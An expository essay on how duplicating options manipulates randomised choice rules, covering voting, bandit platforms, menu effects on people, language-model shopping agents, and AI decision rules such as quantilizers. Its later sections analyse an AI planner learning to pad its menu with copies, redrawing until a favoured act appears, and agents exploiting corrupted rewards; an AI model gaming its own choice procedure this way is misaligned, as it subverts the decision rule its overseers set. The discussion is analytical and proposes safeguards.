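Under plurality with a runoff, splitting a candidate into two clones can make one of them win even if the original candidate would lose to any rival one against one. In one example, 8 of 17 voters rank a candidate first, and the other 9 rank that candidate last and divide their first places equally among three rivals. If the eight supporters split evenly between two clones, each clone has four votes and each rival has three. Both clones reach the runoff, so one of them must win. The probability of an even split is about 0.27 when the supporters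 order the clones at random.

A manipulator sometimes does best by cloning a candidate who has no chance of winning. Under the Borda rule, a candidate gets one point from each voter for every candidate ranked lower. Suppose three voters rank four candidates a, c, b, d, and a fourth voter ranks them d, c, b, a. Then a beats c by 9 points to 8. If c's manager replaces b with three clones, c wins by 16 to 15, however the voters order the clones. The fourth voter places b between c and a, so each extra clone of b widens c's lead over a on that ballot.

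The seven rules also differ in how hard it is to compute a manipulation. For plurality, veto, runoff and maximin (which scores each candidate by its worst one-against-one result), a fast algorithm finds the cheapest cloning that works under at least one order of the clones. For the other three rules, the paper proves that the manager's problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. This holds for Borda when clones have different prices, and for Copeland's rule, which counts one-against-one victories, even when all clones cost the same. For k-approval, where voters approve their top k candidates and k is at least two, even deciding whether free clones could help is NP-hard.

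The labels "NP-hard" and "easy" are poor guides to the actual danger. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and a manager with five candidates can try the possibilities. Maximin counts as easy, but the manipulation relies on voters ordering the clones in a specific cyclic pattern. *Cloning in Elections* records a single success in a million random trials with five voters and twenty clones.

A manipulator who faces a Luce rule avoids these difficulties. Copying an option always raises the chance that it or one of its copies is chosen, the manipulator doesn't have to guess how voters will rank the copies, and one line of algebra gives the best number of copies. Elkind and colleagues mention a setting in which copies would be easy to make, where software agents vote on a joint plan and can produce endless minor variations of it. If these agents chose a plan by a Luce lottery instead of voting,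 each would have a reason to add variations of the plan it prefers.

### Candidates who decide for themselves

Candidates can also manipulate an election by deciding whether to run, a problem known as strategic candidacy. Elkind and colleagues credit the term to the economists Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton. The economists' central condition, candidate stability, requires that no candidate can get a result it prefers by withdrawing. They proved that when candidates don't vote, a rule that is candidate-stable and always elects a unanimous favourite must be a dictatorship, in which one voter's ranking settles every election. Rodríguez-Álvarez extended the analysis to rules that choose by lottery and showed that the only ones meeting the same two conditions are random dictatorships, which draw one voter at random and elect that voter's top candidate.

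A random dictatorship is candidate-stable. If a candidate withdraws, their probability of winning passes to their supporters' next choices, and no other candidate's probability falls. Since each candidate is assumed to prefer their own victory to any other outcome, they have no reason to withdraw.

By the same reasoning, a Luce rule with fixed weights is also candidate-stable, since a departing option's probability is shared out among the rest. Rodríguez-Álvarez's result excludes this rule only because it can pass over a unanimous favourite. So candidate stability doesn't protect against cloning. It means only that no entry would gain by leaving, while the backer of a kind of act gains by adding entries and doesn't care which of them is drawn.

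### Copies on a platform that learns

On many online platforms, outside parties supply the options and profit when the platform picks theirs. A video site, for example, has to learn which videos people like while recommending them. The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit. In each round, an algorithm chooses one "arm" and receives a random reward. Its *regret* is the expected reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm. A good algorithm's regret grows much more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If regret grows in proportion to T, the algorithm keeps losing reward at the same rate and never properly learns which arm is best.

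In *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*, Shin, Lee and Ok (2021) study a bandit problem in which agents register the arms, receive a share of the rewards their arms earn, and can register the same arm many times for free. In the simplest case, the algorithm sometimes explores by trying an arm at random, so an agent with more arms gets more of these trials, as under uniform choice among permissible acts.

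UCB1, a widely used algorithm, involves no lottery but has the same weakness. In round t it chooses the arm with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / number of times tried).

The second term is a bonus for arms about which little is known. Because of it, even a poor arm is tried a number of times that grows with ln T. A copy starts with no record, so it gets the bonus again. Shin and colleagues prove that under UCB1 every agent can always gain by adding another copy of all its arms, even if it knows nothing about their quality. With enough poor arms, the platform's regret grows in proportion to T.

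Platforms can try to detect duplicates and ban the accounts that post them, but this can be costly and prone to error. The proposed repair, H-UCB, requires only a record of who registered each arm. It first chooses an agent by applying the UCB formula to the combined record of all that agent's arms, then applies it again to choose one of those arms. A copy no longer brings the agent extra exploration, and it makes the agent's best arm harder to find within the same number of trials. If every agent knows its best arm and registers only that one, the regret is of order n ln T, where n is the number of agents. Agents could still gain extra exploration by opening more accounts, though a platform can make that harder by asking for a bank account or an identity document.

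In simulations with five agents whose arms paid off with probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9, the weakest agent's revenue rose almost in proportion to its number of copies under UCB1 but stayed flat under H-UCB. However, H-UCB performed badly when agents made copies anyway. In one run, the three weakest agents registered each of their three arms 1,000 times, while the two strongest registered their best arm 10 times and each poor arm 100 times. H-UCB could not find the good arms among so many copies, and its regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds, T. A more robust version, which considers only a random sample of each agent's arms and explores agents more, handled this case. The trade-off is a regret of order √T × ln T.

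The repair also assumes that agents know how good their arms are. *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents* (Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi, 2023) considers agents who know only the distribution from which their arms' average rewards are drawn, like a video maker who can't tell which new video will be popular. Suppose an agent has one arm that always gives a reward and one that never does, without knowing which is which. Copying one at random produces either two good arms and one bad, or one good and two bad. Under UCB, the gain from a second good arm and the loss from a second bad one need not cancel out. For some numbers of rounds, the loss is still small when the process stops, and the agent gains on average by copying. H-UCB has the same flaw because it uses UCB to choose among an agent's arms.

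Their replacement tries all arms a fixed number of times, then commits first to the best-performing agent and then to that agent's best-performing arm. Under some technical assumptions about the rewards, copying arms no longer benefits an agent. But its regret over T rounds is of order √(T ln T), while H-UCB's bound is logarithmic in T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, these are about 3,700 and about 14.

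### How grouping changes human choices

The way someone else divides the options on a menu also affects what people choose. Psychologists call this *partition dependence*. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, attribute it to a tendency to spread money or choices evenly over the visible groups. They report the effect when people give money to beneficiaries, spread experiences over time and select from a menu. In one experiment, participants chose several sweets from three bowls that held four types in total, and seemed to diversify across bowls as well as types.

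Benartzi and Thaler studied *naive diversification* in retirement saving, where savers divide their money evenly among the funds on offer. An even split puts two thirds of the money into stocks if the plan offers domestic stocks, international stocks and bonds, but only one third if it offers stocks, domestic bonds and international bonds. Whoever chooses the funds therefore has a large influence on how much risk the savers take.

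The evidence is mixed. In three experiments using the sweets-in-bowls design, with 300 participants in total, Zax, Bass and colleagues found no clear sign of the effect, though they don't dispute that it occurs elsewhere. Judgements of probability also depend on how one divides the possibilities. For these, FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* lists a 2025 replication that was mostly successful but found weaker effects.

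An even split cannot explain choices when people may pick only one item, which is the case closest to a lottery over acts. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein gave 299 people four menus of six items each, and some participants received what they chose. Three items of one type each had their own line, and the three of the other type were all named on a single line. Participants wrote down one item, so choosing from the shared line took no extra effort. The table shows how often they chose an item of the first type named. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much the odds of choosing that type rose when its items had separate lines.

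| Menu | Separate lines | One shared line | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or environmental charities | 85.4% | 52.9% | 5.2 |
| Science-fiction films or romantic comedies | 78.1% | 54.2% | 3.0 |
| Books on behavioural or life science | 79.1% | 31.7% | 8.2 |
| Popular science or world news magazines | 70.0% | 28.2% | 5.9 |

A Luce rule that gave each line a fixed weight, whether it named one item or three, would multiply the odds by nine, because the ratio of lines changes from 1:3 to 3:1. As a group, people's choices shifted a good part of the way towards that ninefold change, although every menu contained the same six items.

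The effect also appeared when money was at stake. In one study, 199 people chose among six gambles. 22 per cent took one of the three riskier gambles when each had its own border, compared with 7 per cent when one border enclosed all three. In another study, 801 people decided how much of 10 dollars to give to a stranger, first picking a range. 54 per cent gave two dollars or more when four of the five ranges lay below two dollars, compared with 73 per cent when only one range did.

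Tannenbaum and colleagues favour the explanation that people take separate listing as a sign of popularity. Participants in one study estimated that separately listed items were more popular, by 23 percentage points on average, and these estimates statistically accounted for about half of the effect on choice. Another possible explanation is that separate lines attract attention, but attention should make unpleasant options less appealing. When 201 people had to pick a household chore, 82 per cent picked an indoor one if the indoor chores had separate lines, against 44 per cent if they shared one. If the popularity explanation is right, people are making an inference that a program applying the Luce rule does not make. The inference is reasonable when an honest person drew up the menu, and a manipulator exploits the trust behind it.

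### Language models as choosers

Companies now use language models as shopping agents, and sellers can list the same product several times. Whether this increases sales depends on how the models choose. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior (2025)* tested 17 models in over 80,000 trials and found that ratings, prices and persuasive prompts affected them much more than they affected people. When ratings were equal, the models chose the cheaper product almost every time. With choices this consistent, duplicate listings would matter mainly among close competitors, as under softmax at a low temperature.

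Models also respond to where an option appears. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) cites earlier findings that a shopping agent's purchase depends on a product's place in the listing, and that models prefer the first answer when they judge pairs. This alone could let a seller gain sales by adding copies. Suppose that a model always buys the first product it sees and that the site shuffles its listings. A seller with one of eight listings makes an eighth of the sales. If the seller adds three copies, its share rises to 4/11, or 36 per cent, the same as under a uniform lottery, although the model never randomises.

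None of these experiments tests cloning directly, which would require keeping the rival products fixed and varying only the number of near-identical listings for one product. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) has a similar layout, a mock shop that shows models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google eight products in a grid, but it fills the grid with eight representative products from each category. The shopping benchmark *WebMall* (2025) removes exact duplicates before it distributes offers among its four shops, though the same product can still appear in several of them. If a test began with eight equally attractive products and added three copies of one, a model that treats every listing as a separate option would choose the copied product 36 per cent of the time, while a model that treats the copies as one option would still choose it 12.5 per cent of the time.

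## Manipulation by the agent that applies the rule

An agent usually has to work out its own options, so copies can appear on the menu even when no manager or seller wants them there. Sometimes the agent's search happens to return more variants of one kind of act than of another. In other cases the agent, or a part of it that serves a single objective, benefits from dividing one kind of act into more options.

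### Copies that nobody intends

Freeman, Brill and Conitzer, in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*, describe a robot that has to cross a shallow stream. It can put on rain boots and wade, or walk some distance to a bridge. If its planner lists complete sequences of steps, wading appears twice, because the robot can put on either the left or the right boot first. A robot that chooses uniformly among these plans takes the bridge a third of the time instead of half.

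If wading needs k preparatory steps that the robot can do in any order, there are k! sequences. With three steps, wading has six entries and the bridge's probability is 1/7. With five, wading has 120 entries and the bridge's probability is 1/121. A lottery over sequences therefore favours acts that need a lot of preparation, even though the need for preparation is, if anything, a reason to avoid an act.

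In Freeman and colleagues' version, the voters are algorithms that rank the plans by criteria such as the time each takes or the risk of getting wet. A planner routinely produces copies. Freeman and colleagues think that copies may matter less in political elections, because a strong candidate who is willing and able to copy a rival's platform may be hard to find.

Software that designs molecules has the same problem. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2025) studies generative flow networks, which build an object step by step and should produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward. This target is a Luce rule over molecules. The software represents a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes, and different steps can lead to the same graph. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (2024) describes a graph with three interchangeable nodes. Attaching a new node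 to any of them gives the same graph, but the usual training method counts it as three results, which makes the flow of probability towards that graph three times too large.

Kim and colleagues show that these errors are systematic. When the software adds one node at a time, it produces too many graphs with few symmetries, because their nodes can be numbered in more distinct ways. A chain of three nodes has three distinct numberings, one for each choice of the middle node, while a triangle has only one. If both graphs have the same reward and each numbered version has the same weight, the chain appears three times as often as the triangle. The bias affects many real molecules, since more than half of those in the ZINC250k dataset have some symmetry.

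Scaling each graph's reward by its number of symmetries fixes the problem. The chain has two symmetries (leaving it alone and flipping it) and the triangle has six. The totals become 3 × 2 and 1 × 6, so the two graphs are equally likely again. This works because the number of copies can be calculated, whereas no formula gives the number of ways to describe "longest-waiting first".

A related bias arises in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for results. Some methods add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices, so that it keeps exploring. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, consider three actions, two of which lead to the same next state. An agent that chooses evenly among the actions reaches that state two thirds of the time and explores the alternative less. They instead reward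 the agent for spreading its visits over next states, which amounts to treating redundant actions as one. They report that this works in a maze with several added copies of the action "right".

When a language model writes the menu, its habits determine which options have near-duplicates. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models many open-ended requests and drew ten answers to each request from each model. They counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different names counted as one. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3 Opus averaged 2.0.

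Recent models still repeat themselves. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a similar count on a different set of questions, chosen because they allow many good answers. Six models averaged between 2.3 and 3.7 kinds of answer in ten answers, with GPT-6-Sol the highest. The number usually fell when the models could use a memory system that stores what a user has said in earlier conversations. On average across these systems, all ten answers were of one kind for about 34 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent without any history.

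Suppose an assistant uses ten such answers as its menu and draws one uniformly at random. If seven are variants of the same proposal, the assistant chooses that proposal with probability 0.7, whatever its merits. If all ten are variants of it, changing the lottery cannot help, because the menu contains no other kind of act.

### When the agent gains from copies

An agent has an incentive to add copies under three conditions:

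1. It cares which act the lottery selects.
2. It controls how finely the menu lists the options.
3. Duplicates cost it little.

An agent that fully accepts the weighted force rule does not meet the first condition. In the hospital example, it aims to choose option B (longest-waiting first) four times in ten, and copies would prevent that. But the hospital's assistant may consist of several parts, including one that developers trained only to shorten waiting times. That part meets the first condition, and it also meets the second if it proposes entries for B that go onto the menu unedited. The third is usually easy to meet in software, where adding an entry takes only a line of text. Such a part may also have access to the exact forces, which an outside backer would have to guess. If another part does the same for option A (sickest first), the two parts compete just as outside parties would.

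Words such as "cares" and "wants" suggest that the agent has to plan the manipulation. Training can produce it without any plan. Suppose that a planner writes the hospital's menu, a separate program draws from it by the weighted force rule, and the planner earns a reward whenever the draw falls on B. At first the planner is equally likely to write a short menu, with one entry for B, and a long menu, with three. The short menu earns the reward with probability 2/5 and the long menu with probability 2/3. After each round, the developers retrain the planner to imitate the menus that earned a reward. This multiplies the odds of the long menu by

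(2/3) / (2/5) = 5/3.

The long menu's share rises from 50 per cent to 62.5 per cent after one round, 93 per cent after five and 99 per cent after ten. This would happen even if the planner consisted of a single number, the probability of writing the long menu, and had no understanding of the lottery.

Rewarding the planner for both objectives does not prevent this. Suppose it earns 6 when the draw falls on A and 4 when the draw falls on B, in line with their forces. It earns 5.2 on average from a menu with one entry each, and about 5.6 from a menu with three entries for A and one for B. Training therefore favours copies of A, and it would favour leaving B out even more, since that earns 6 every time. The planner learns to maximise through its choice of menu, although the program that makes the draw still follows the weighted force rule. This defeats the purpose of the lottery, though defenders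 of maximising may see nothing wrong with it.

The entropy bonus can also make copies attractive to an agent that does not write its menu but can influence which menus it will face. Suppose the agent maximises utility plus T times the entropy of its choices, where T is the temperature. A menu of n interchangeable acts, each with utility u, is then worth u + T ln n, where T ln n is the same bonus that copies get under softmax. At a temperature of 1, a menu of 20 interchangeable acts with utility 3 is worth about 6, so the agent prefers it to a menu with a single act of utility 5, even though it loses 2 units of utility by doing so. If the entropy bonus covered only differences in results, as Baram and colleagues propose, the menu of 20 acts would be worth 3.

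### One lottery or several

The hospital's assistant can change the odds without adding an entry. Suppose it first chooses between the two kinds of act and then, if it has chosen B, picks one of the three rooms. The first lottery has forces of 6 and 4, so B has a probability of 0.4 and each room has a probability of 0.4/3, or about 0.13. If the assistant instead chooses among all four entries at once, B has a probability of two thirds, as before.

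Both procedures use the weighted force rule. Luce's choice axiom would make them agree only if the first lottery gave B the combined force of its three rooms, 12. The staged version instead gives B a force of 4, because the choice of room makes no difference to either patient. The rule applies to acts, and both "longest-waiting first" and "longest-waiting first in room two" are acts.

The assistant could also arrange the stages as a series of two-entry lotteries, with the winner of each going on to the next. A wins each lottery against a room for B with probability 0.6, so its overall chance depends on how many such lotteries it has to win.

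| Arrangement | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| The rooms compete first, and the winner meets A | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Two rooms compete, the winner meets A, and the winner of that meets the third room | 0.360 | 0.640 |
| All four entries in one lottery | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| A meets each room in turn | 0.216 | 0.784 |

An agent that favours B can therefore nearly double B's probability by arranging the stages, without changing the four entries or their forces. The difference can also arise by accident. A program that decides step by step may choose the patient before the room, while a program that compares complete plans includes all the rooms in one comparison. Fixing the order in advance, so that the kind of act is always chosen first, prevents this. Nested rules build that order into the lottery.

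### Drawing again

An agent could also keep the menu unchanged and repeat the draw until it gets the act it favours. If the assistant draws once more when the first draw gives A, B's probability rises from 0.4 to 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. With up to four extra draws it is 0.92, and with no limit it is 1.

The weighted force rule forbids redrawing after A if the agent intends to do so from the start. The rule concerns the probability of performing an act, and an agent that will redraw whenever it draws A has a probability of more than 0.4 of performing B. Peterson's account of randomising supports this reading. He says that an agent who randomises between two canteens remains uncertain about where it will eat until it has entered one of them, and that the probabilities stay the same until then. An agent that plans to redraw until it gets canteen B does not have this uncertainty.

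The harder case is an agent that had no such plan. It draws A and, before acting, asks again what to do. Both options are still open and their forces haven't changed, so the rule again calls for a lottery with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the agent applied the rule afresh at every moment, it would keep drawing lots until the chance to act had passed. Anyone who uses the rule therefore has to add that the first draw for each choice is final. A separate program can enforce this by making the draw once and recording the result.

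### Is writing the menu an act?

The rule's wording does less to prevent duplication, because the rule starts from a menu and sets no conditions on how the agent arrived at it. An agent that lists doing B in each of three rooms as three separate options, then draws once, still performs every act on its menu with exactly the required probability.

A defender of the rule could reply that writing a menu is an act with consequences for both patients, so the agent should assess it too. Suppose the force of writing a menu is the average force of the act that results. The menu with one entry for B then has a force of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2, and the menu with three entries for B has a force of about 4.7. If the agent chooses between the menus by the weighted force rule, it picks the short one with a probability of about 0.53, and B's overall probability is also about 0.53.

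But the list of possible menus is also a menu, and it can contain copies too. The four entries of the long menu can be ordered in 24 ways, and the two entries of the short menu in two. If the agent lists each order separately, the probability of some version of the long menu rises to 0.92 and B's overall probability rises to 0.64. To prevent that, the agent would have to assess how it writes the list of menus, and so on without end. It could avoid this regress by always writing the menu with the greatest average force, but that menu contains only A, so no lottery would remain.

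Peterson discusses a related objection, which Bader quotes, that if an agent should randomise among several acts, the randomised act might itself be right to the highest degree. Peterson answers that the weighted force rule is "a claim about rationality, not about morality". On this view, morality determines how right A and B are, and rationality determines how the agent should choose given those degrees.

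This reply may exempt the lottery from moral assessment, but it does not exempt the choice of menu. Listing B three times makes it less likely that the sickest patient goes first, and a consequentialist has to count that effect whether the rule then applied to the menu belongs to morality or to rationality. Bader also doubts that the distinction between morality and rationality is much help. He finds it unclear how to separate the two, and thinks that rival theories would end up agreeing about what an agent should do and disagreeing only about which kind of "should" it is.

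The regress does no harm if the probability of choosing each kind of act depends only on which kinds are on the menu. The agent would then gain nothing by writing one menu rather than another with the same kinds of act.

### Safeguards

One proposal is to fix the menu before anyone knows the weights. This gives little protection against plain copies, because they make their kind of act more likely under any positive weights. It is more useful against variants that depend on exact scores, such as the wasteful version of A described earlier, which works only for someone who knows how it will shift the scale. Fixing the menu early also stops the agent from adding entries after an unwelcome draw.

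Separating the lister from the chooser helps more, because the part with a stake in the outcome no longer controls the menu. The separation has to extend to training. In the planner example, different programs wrote the menu and made the draw, but the planner still learned to add copies because its reward depended on the result. Developers could instead reward the lister before the draw, for example based on how many different kinds of act it finds. This removes the incentive to add copies, but the lister can still add them by accident. Most answers from the language models in *NoveltyBench* and *MemBubble* were repeats, even though the models had no stake in any lottery.

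A direct test is to duplicate one entry, run the choice again and check that the kind probabilities stay the same. This requires no judgement about intentions, and it catches accidental as well as deliberate copying. The weighted force rule fails, because a second entry for B raises B's probability from 0.4 to 0.57. One calculation is enough for a rule with a known formula, but if a language model chooses in some unknown way, the tester has to estimate the probabilities from repeated trials. With about 130 trials for each menu, the tester would detect a change of this size four times in five, at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

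If a rule fails the test, a program can remove duplicates before the draw. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) includes a simple procedure that goes through generated answers in order and drops each one whose similarity to any answer already kept exceeds a threshold. The result depends on how well the program recognises equivalent entries. The classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained to do this agreed with human judgements on 79 per cent of test pairs.

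Even an accurate filter of this type can give results that depend on the order of the list. Suppose it treats two entries for B as equivalent if their waits differ by at most a minute, and the menu lists B three times, with waits of zero, one and two minutes. If the one-minute entry comes first, the filter drops the other two. If the zero-minute entry comes first, the filter drops the one-minute entry but keeps the two-minute entry, so B appears twice. Assuming these small differences in waiting have a negligible effect on the forces, B's probability is 0.4 in the first case and 0.57 in the second. Shuffling the entries before filtering would at least prevent the lister from choosing between these results.

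## Giving probability to kinds of act before their variants

An alternative to filtering copies out of the menu is to change the formula so that it assigns probability to each kind of act first, then divides it among the variants. The hospital's staged lottery did this in the simplest way, by drawing a kind of act and then picking a room. Several better-known rules follow the same idea but still favour acts with more force or utility. They differ in how much a kind of act gains from having several variants and in how they group options.

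### Nested logit

Economists use nested logit to predict choices among options that fall into groups, or nests. Here each kind of act is a nest. If its n variants have weights w₁ to wₙ under the Luce rule, the kind as a whole has the weight

K = (w₁^(1/λ) + … + wₙ^(1/λ))^λ,

where λ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. The agent draws a kind with a probability proportional to K, then draws one of its variants with a probability proportional to w^(1/λ). If all n variants have the same weight w, the formula simplifies to

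K = (n × w^(1/λ))^λ = n^λ × w.

At λ = 1, the n copies multiply the kind's weight by n, as under the Luce rule. As λ approaches 0, n^λ approaches 1 and the gain from copying disappears. At λ = 0.5, three copies of option B (longest-waiting first) have a combined weight of 4 × √3, or about 6.9. Option A (sickest first) has a force of 6, so B's kind has a probability of about 54 per cent.

| Copies of B | λ near 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
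|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.467 | 0.536 | 0.667 |
| 14 | 0.400 | 0.563 | 0.714 | 0.903 |
| 149 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.891 | 0.990 |

In a random utility model, the exponent λ reflects how much of the noise the variants share. If the noise unique to each variant follows the double exponential (Gumbel) distribution with temperature λT, the highest of n draws is on average λT ln n above a single draw. The utility bonus from copying is therefore λ times the softmax bonus of T ln n.

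With any fixed λ above zero, someone who can easily add copies still gains from doing so. B needs 14 copies to reach 90 per cent at λ = 1, 183 at λ = 0.5 and 33,216 at λ = 0.25, and a program could write even the longest of these lists quickly. The backer described earlier, who gains 100 if B is chosen and pays 1 per entry, still does best with 11 entries at λ = 0.5, though B's probability is then 69 per cent instead of the 88 per cent at λ = 1.

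Economists estimate λ from people's choices, but the designer of an agent has to choose it. It should be above zero for rooms with unobserved differences and as close to zero as possible for entries that differ only in wording. A single λ therefore cannot suit a kind that contains three different rooms and a thousand descriptions of each.

Nested logit also handles variants of unequal quality. Suppose B has force 4 in a warm room and force 3 in a cold one. At λ = 0.5, the kind's weight is √(16 + 9) = 5, compared with 7 under the Luce rule. As λ approaches 0, the weight approaches 4, the force of the best variant, and the agent almost never uses the cold room.

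Giving each kind the force of its best variant prevents a rival from lowering the kind's weight by adding bad variants to it. Using the average force would also make exact copies harmless, but it would allow this manipulation. For example, if B's backer adds "sickest first, after an hour's delay" to A with force 2, A's average falls from 6 to 4 and B's probability rises to one half.

### The attribute rule

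Nested logit puts each option in one group, but an option can resemble one rival in some respects and another rival in others. The attribute rule of Gul and colleagues allows for this. Each attribute x has a positive value v(x), and each option a has the attribute with some intensity i(x, a), which is a whole number and may be zero. The agent first draws an attribute from those present on the menu, with a probability proportional to its value. It then draws an option that has this attribute, with a probability proportional to intensity. Therefore

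p(a) = sum over all attributes x on the menu of [v(x)/V] × [i(x, a)/I(x)],

where V is the total value of the attributes on the menu and I(x) is the total intensity of x across all options.

Suppose the two attributes in the hospital case are "serves medical need", with value 6, and "serves the longest wait", with value 4. If only A has the first attribute and only B has the second, B's kind probability is 0.4 however many rooms there are.

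The compromise C, which partly serves both patients, has both attributes. We can represent its degree of 0.7 on each objective by giving C an intensity of 7 on both attributes, and A and B an intensity of 10 on the one attribute each has. A's probability is then 0.6 × 10/17 = 6/17, B's is 4/17 and C's is 7/17, the same as under the weighted force rule.

If the menu lists B in three rooms, A's probability stays at 6/17. B's kind probability rises from 0.24 to 0.32, and C, the only other option with B's attribute, loses the same amount. No number of copies can raise B's kind probability above 0.4. A second copy of C raises C's kind probability from 7/17 to 14/24, and with enough copies it approaches 1, because C competes for both attributes. The attribute rule therefore protects an option only from copies of options that share no attribute with it.

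Gul and colleagues' main theorem reflects this limit. They show that in a sufficiently varied setting, a choice rule satisfies two conditions if and only if it is an attribute rule in which, for every attribute, at least two options have only that attribute. The first condition is the weakened form of independence, which applies only between sets of options that don't overlap. The second, "elimination of duplicates", requires that adding a duplicate of something already on the menu leaves the odds of non-overlapping options unchanged. In such a setting, an observer could work out the attributes, their relative values and the options' relative intensities from the choice probabilities alone.

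The theorem does not show that every attribute rule resists copying, because resistance depends on the choice of attributes. The Luce rule, for example, is an attribute rule in which each option has an attribute that no other option shares. Gul and colleagues also prove that every attribute rule is a random utility model, and that attribute rules can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes, so the family is very broad.

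When an agent chooses over time, offering an option again later can even reduce its overall probability. Suppose the assistant can choose A, choose B or wait at nine o'clock and again at five past, and must choose A or B at ten past. When the rule is extended to such problems, waiting has each attribute with an intensity equal to the number of later chances to choose an option that has it. With values of 6 for A and 4 for B, A's overall probability is 0.6. If the hospital removes A from the list at ten past, it rises to 0.64, because waiting then offers fewer chances to choose A and the assistant is more inclined to choose it at once.

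### Splitting an option and its base probability

A base distribution offers another way to make copies harmless, without a fixed list of groups. The agent begins with a base probability b for each option and then adjusts it for utility:

p(a) = b(a) × exp(u(a)/T) / (b(a₁) × exp(u(a₁)/T) + … + b(aₙ) × exp(u(aₙ)/T)).

Suppose that someone splits option a into a′ and a″, which have the same utility. If their base probabilities add up to b(a), their combined term in the formula is

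(b(a′) + b(a″)) × exp(u(a)/T) = b(a) × exp(u(a)/T),

so the split changes no kind probability. The same holds if we use forces instead of exponentials. With a base probability of 1/2 each, A and B have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If B's half is divided among three rooms, each room has a base of 1/6 and a product of 4/6. The three products add up to 2, compared with 3 for A, so B stays at 0.4. If instead each of the four labels on the menu has a base probability of 1/4, B's kind probability is two thirds, as under the weighted force rule.

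A base distribution protects against splitting only if it does not depend on how the menu lists the options. One such base is how often staff have chosen each act in the past. If doctors have treated the longest-waiting patient first in half of all cases, describing those cases room by room doesn't make them more common. But if a room that nobody has used is added, someone must decide how much base probability to give it and which options to take it from.

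A uniform base over labels gives more probability to whichever group has more labels. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) describe a player in the video game Montezuma's Revenge who can open with one of five moves: down, left, right, up or jump. A player who chooses uniformly picks something other than "down" four times in five. They show that a player who always takes the move with the highest reward has a similar tendency. If we swap the rewards among the moves in every possible way, at least four times as many arrangements favour another move as favour "down".

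That argument assumes each move can have its own reward. If the four other moves were duplicates, they would always share one reward, and swapping that reward with the reward for "down" would favour each side equally often. The larger group has an advantage under maximising only because its four outcomes can differ in value.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* uses a base distribution to limit what an agent does in pursuit of a utility function that may be wrong. It ranks the options by utility, keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to their base probabilities. If the last option would push the total past q, only the part of its base probability needed to reach q counts. *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests a base distribution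 made up of the acts a human might perform, weighted by how likely a human is to perform them.

The safety guarantee follows from the definition. Since the agent draws from a fraction q of the base distribution, it can choose no option with more than 1/q times its base probability. If each act does some hidden amount of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is also at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution. A quantilizer that uses the top 10 per cent therefore does at most ten times as much harm on average as drawing from the base directly.

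Dividing an option's base probability among its variants changes none of this, but giving every label equal base probability does. Suppose a menu has 1,000 labels, and a flaw in the utility function makes one harmful act score highest. An agent that draws uniformly from the top 10 per cent chooses that act with probability 1/100. If someone lists the harmful act in 100 variants, the menu has 1,099 labels, and the variants fill 100 of the 109.9 places in the top 10 per cent. The agent now chooses the harmful act with a probability of about 0.91. With 111 variants, the agent is certain to choose it, which no finite number of copies could achieve under the Luce rule.

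The guarantee still holds in this example but no longer offers protection. The 111 variants make up a tenth of the base distribution, so a tenfold increase can bring their combined probability to 1. MIRI warns that quantilization "depends strongly on how we specify the action distribution".

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, found the same problem in agents that learn from rewards they may misperceive. In their example, one action leads to a good state, and every other action leads to a state that looks slightly better but is worthless. A softmax agent chooses the worthless state almost every time if enough actions lead to it. An agent that instead picks uniformly at random among the states that look good enough chooses each state half the time.

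Often an agent can't stay in the best state, so it has to choose a policy, a complete plan of behaviour. Everitt and colleagues point out that choosing at random among the best policies brings the problem back. A single misleading state may be reachable in many ways, so a large share of the high-scoring policies may get their reward from it. They propose selecting policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states, drawing a state at random from these sets, and following the policy whose set contains it. They regard this as a theoretical definition that would need too much data and computation in practice.

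Grouping by states also assumes that nobody has split the states. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if a fraction f of states is corrupt, the average reward lost per step is at most 1 − (1 − √f)², on a scale from 0 to 1. With one corrupt state in 1,000, this limit is about 0.06. Adding an irrelevant detail with ten possible values to that state's description turns it into ten corrupt states among 1,009 and raises the limit to about 0.19.

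A base distribution drawn from human behaviour can be built without counting labels. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers that imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. In all three tasks, they outperformed agents trained to maximise a flawed score. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the task where the agent controlled a hopping robot, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

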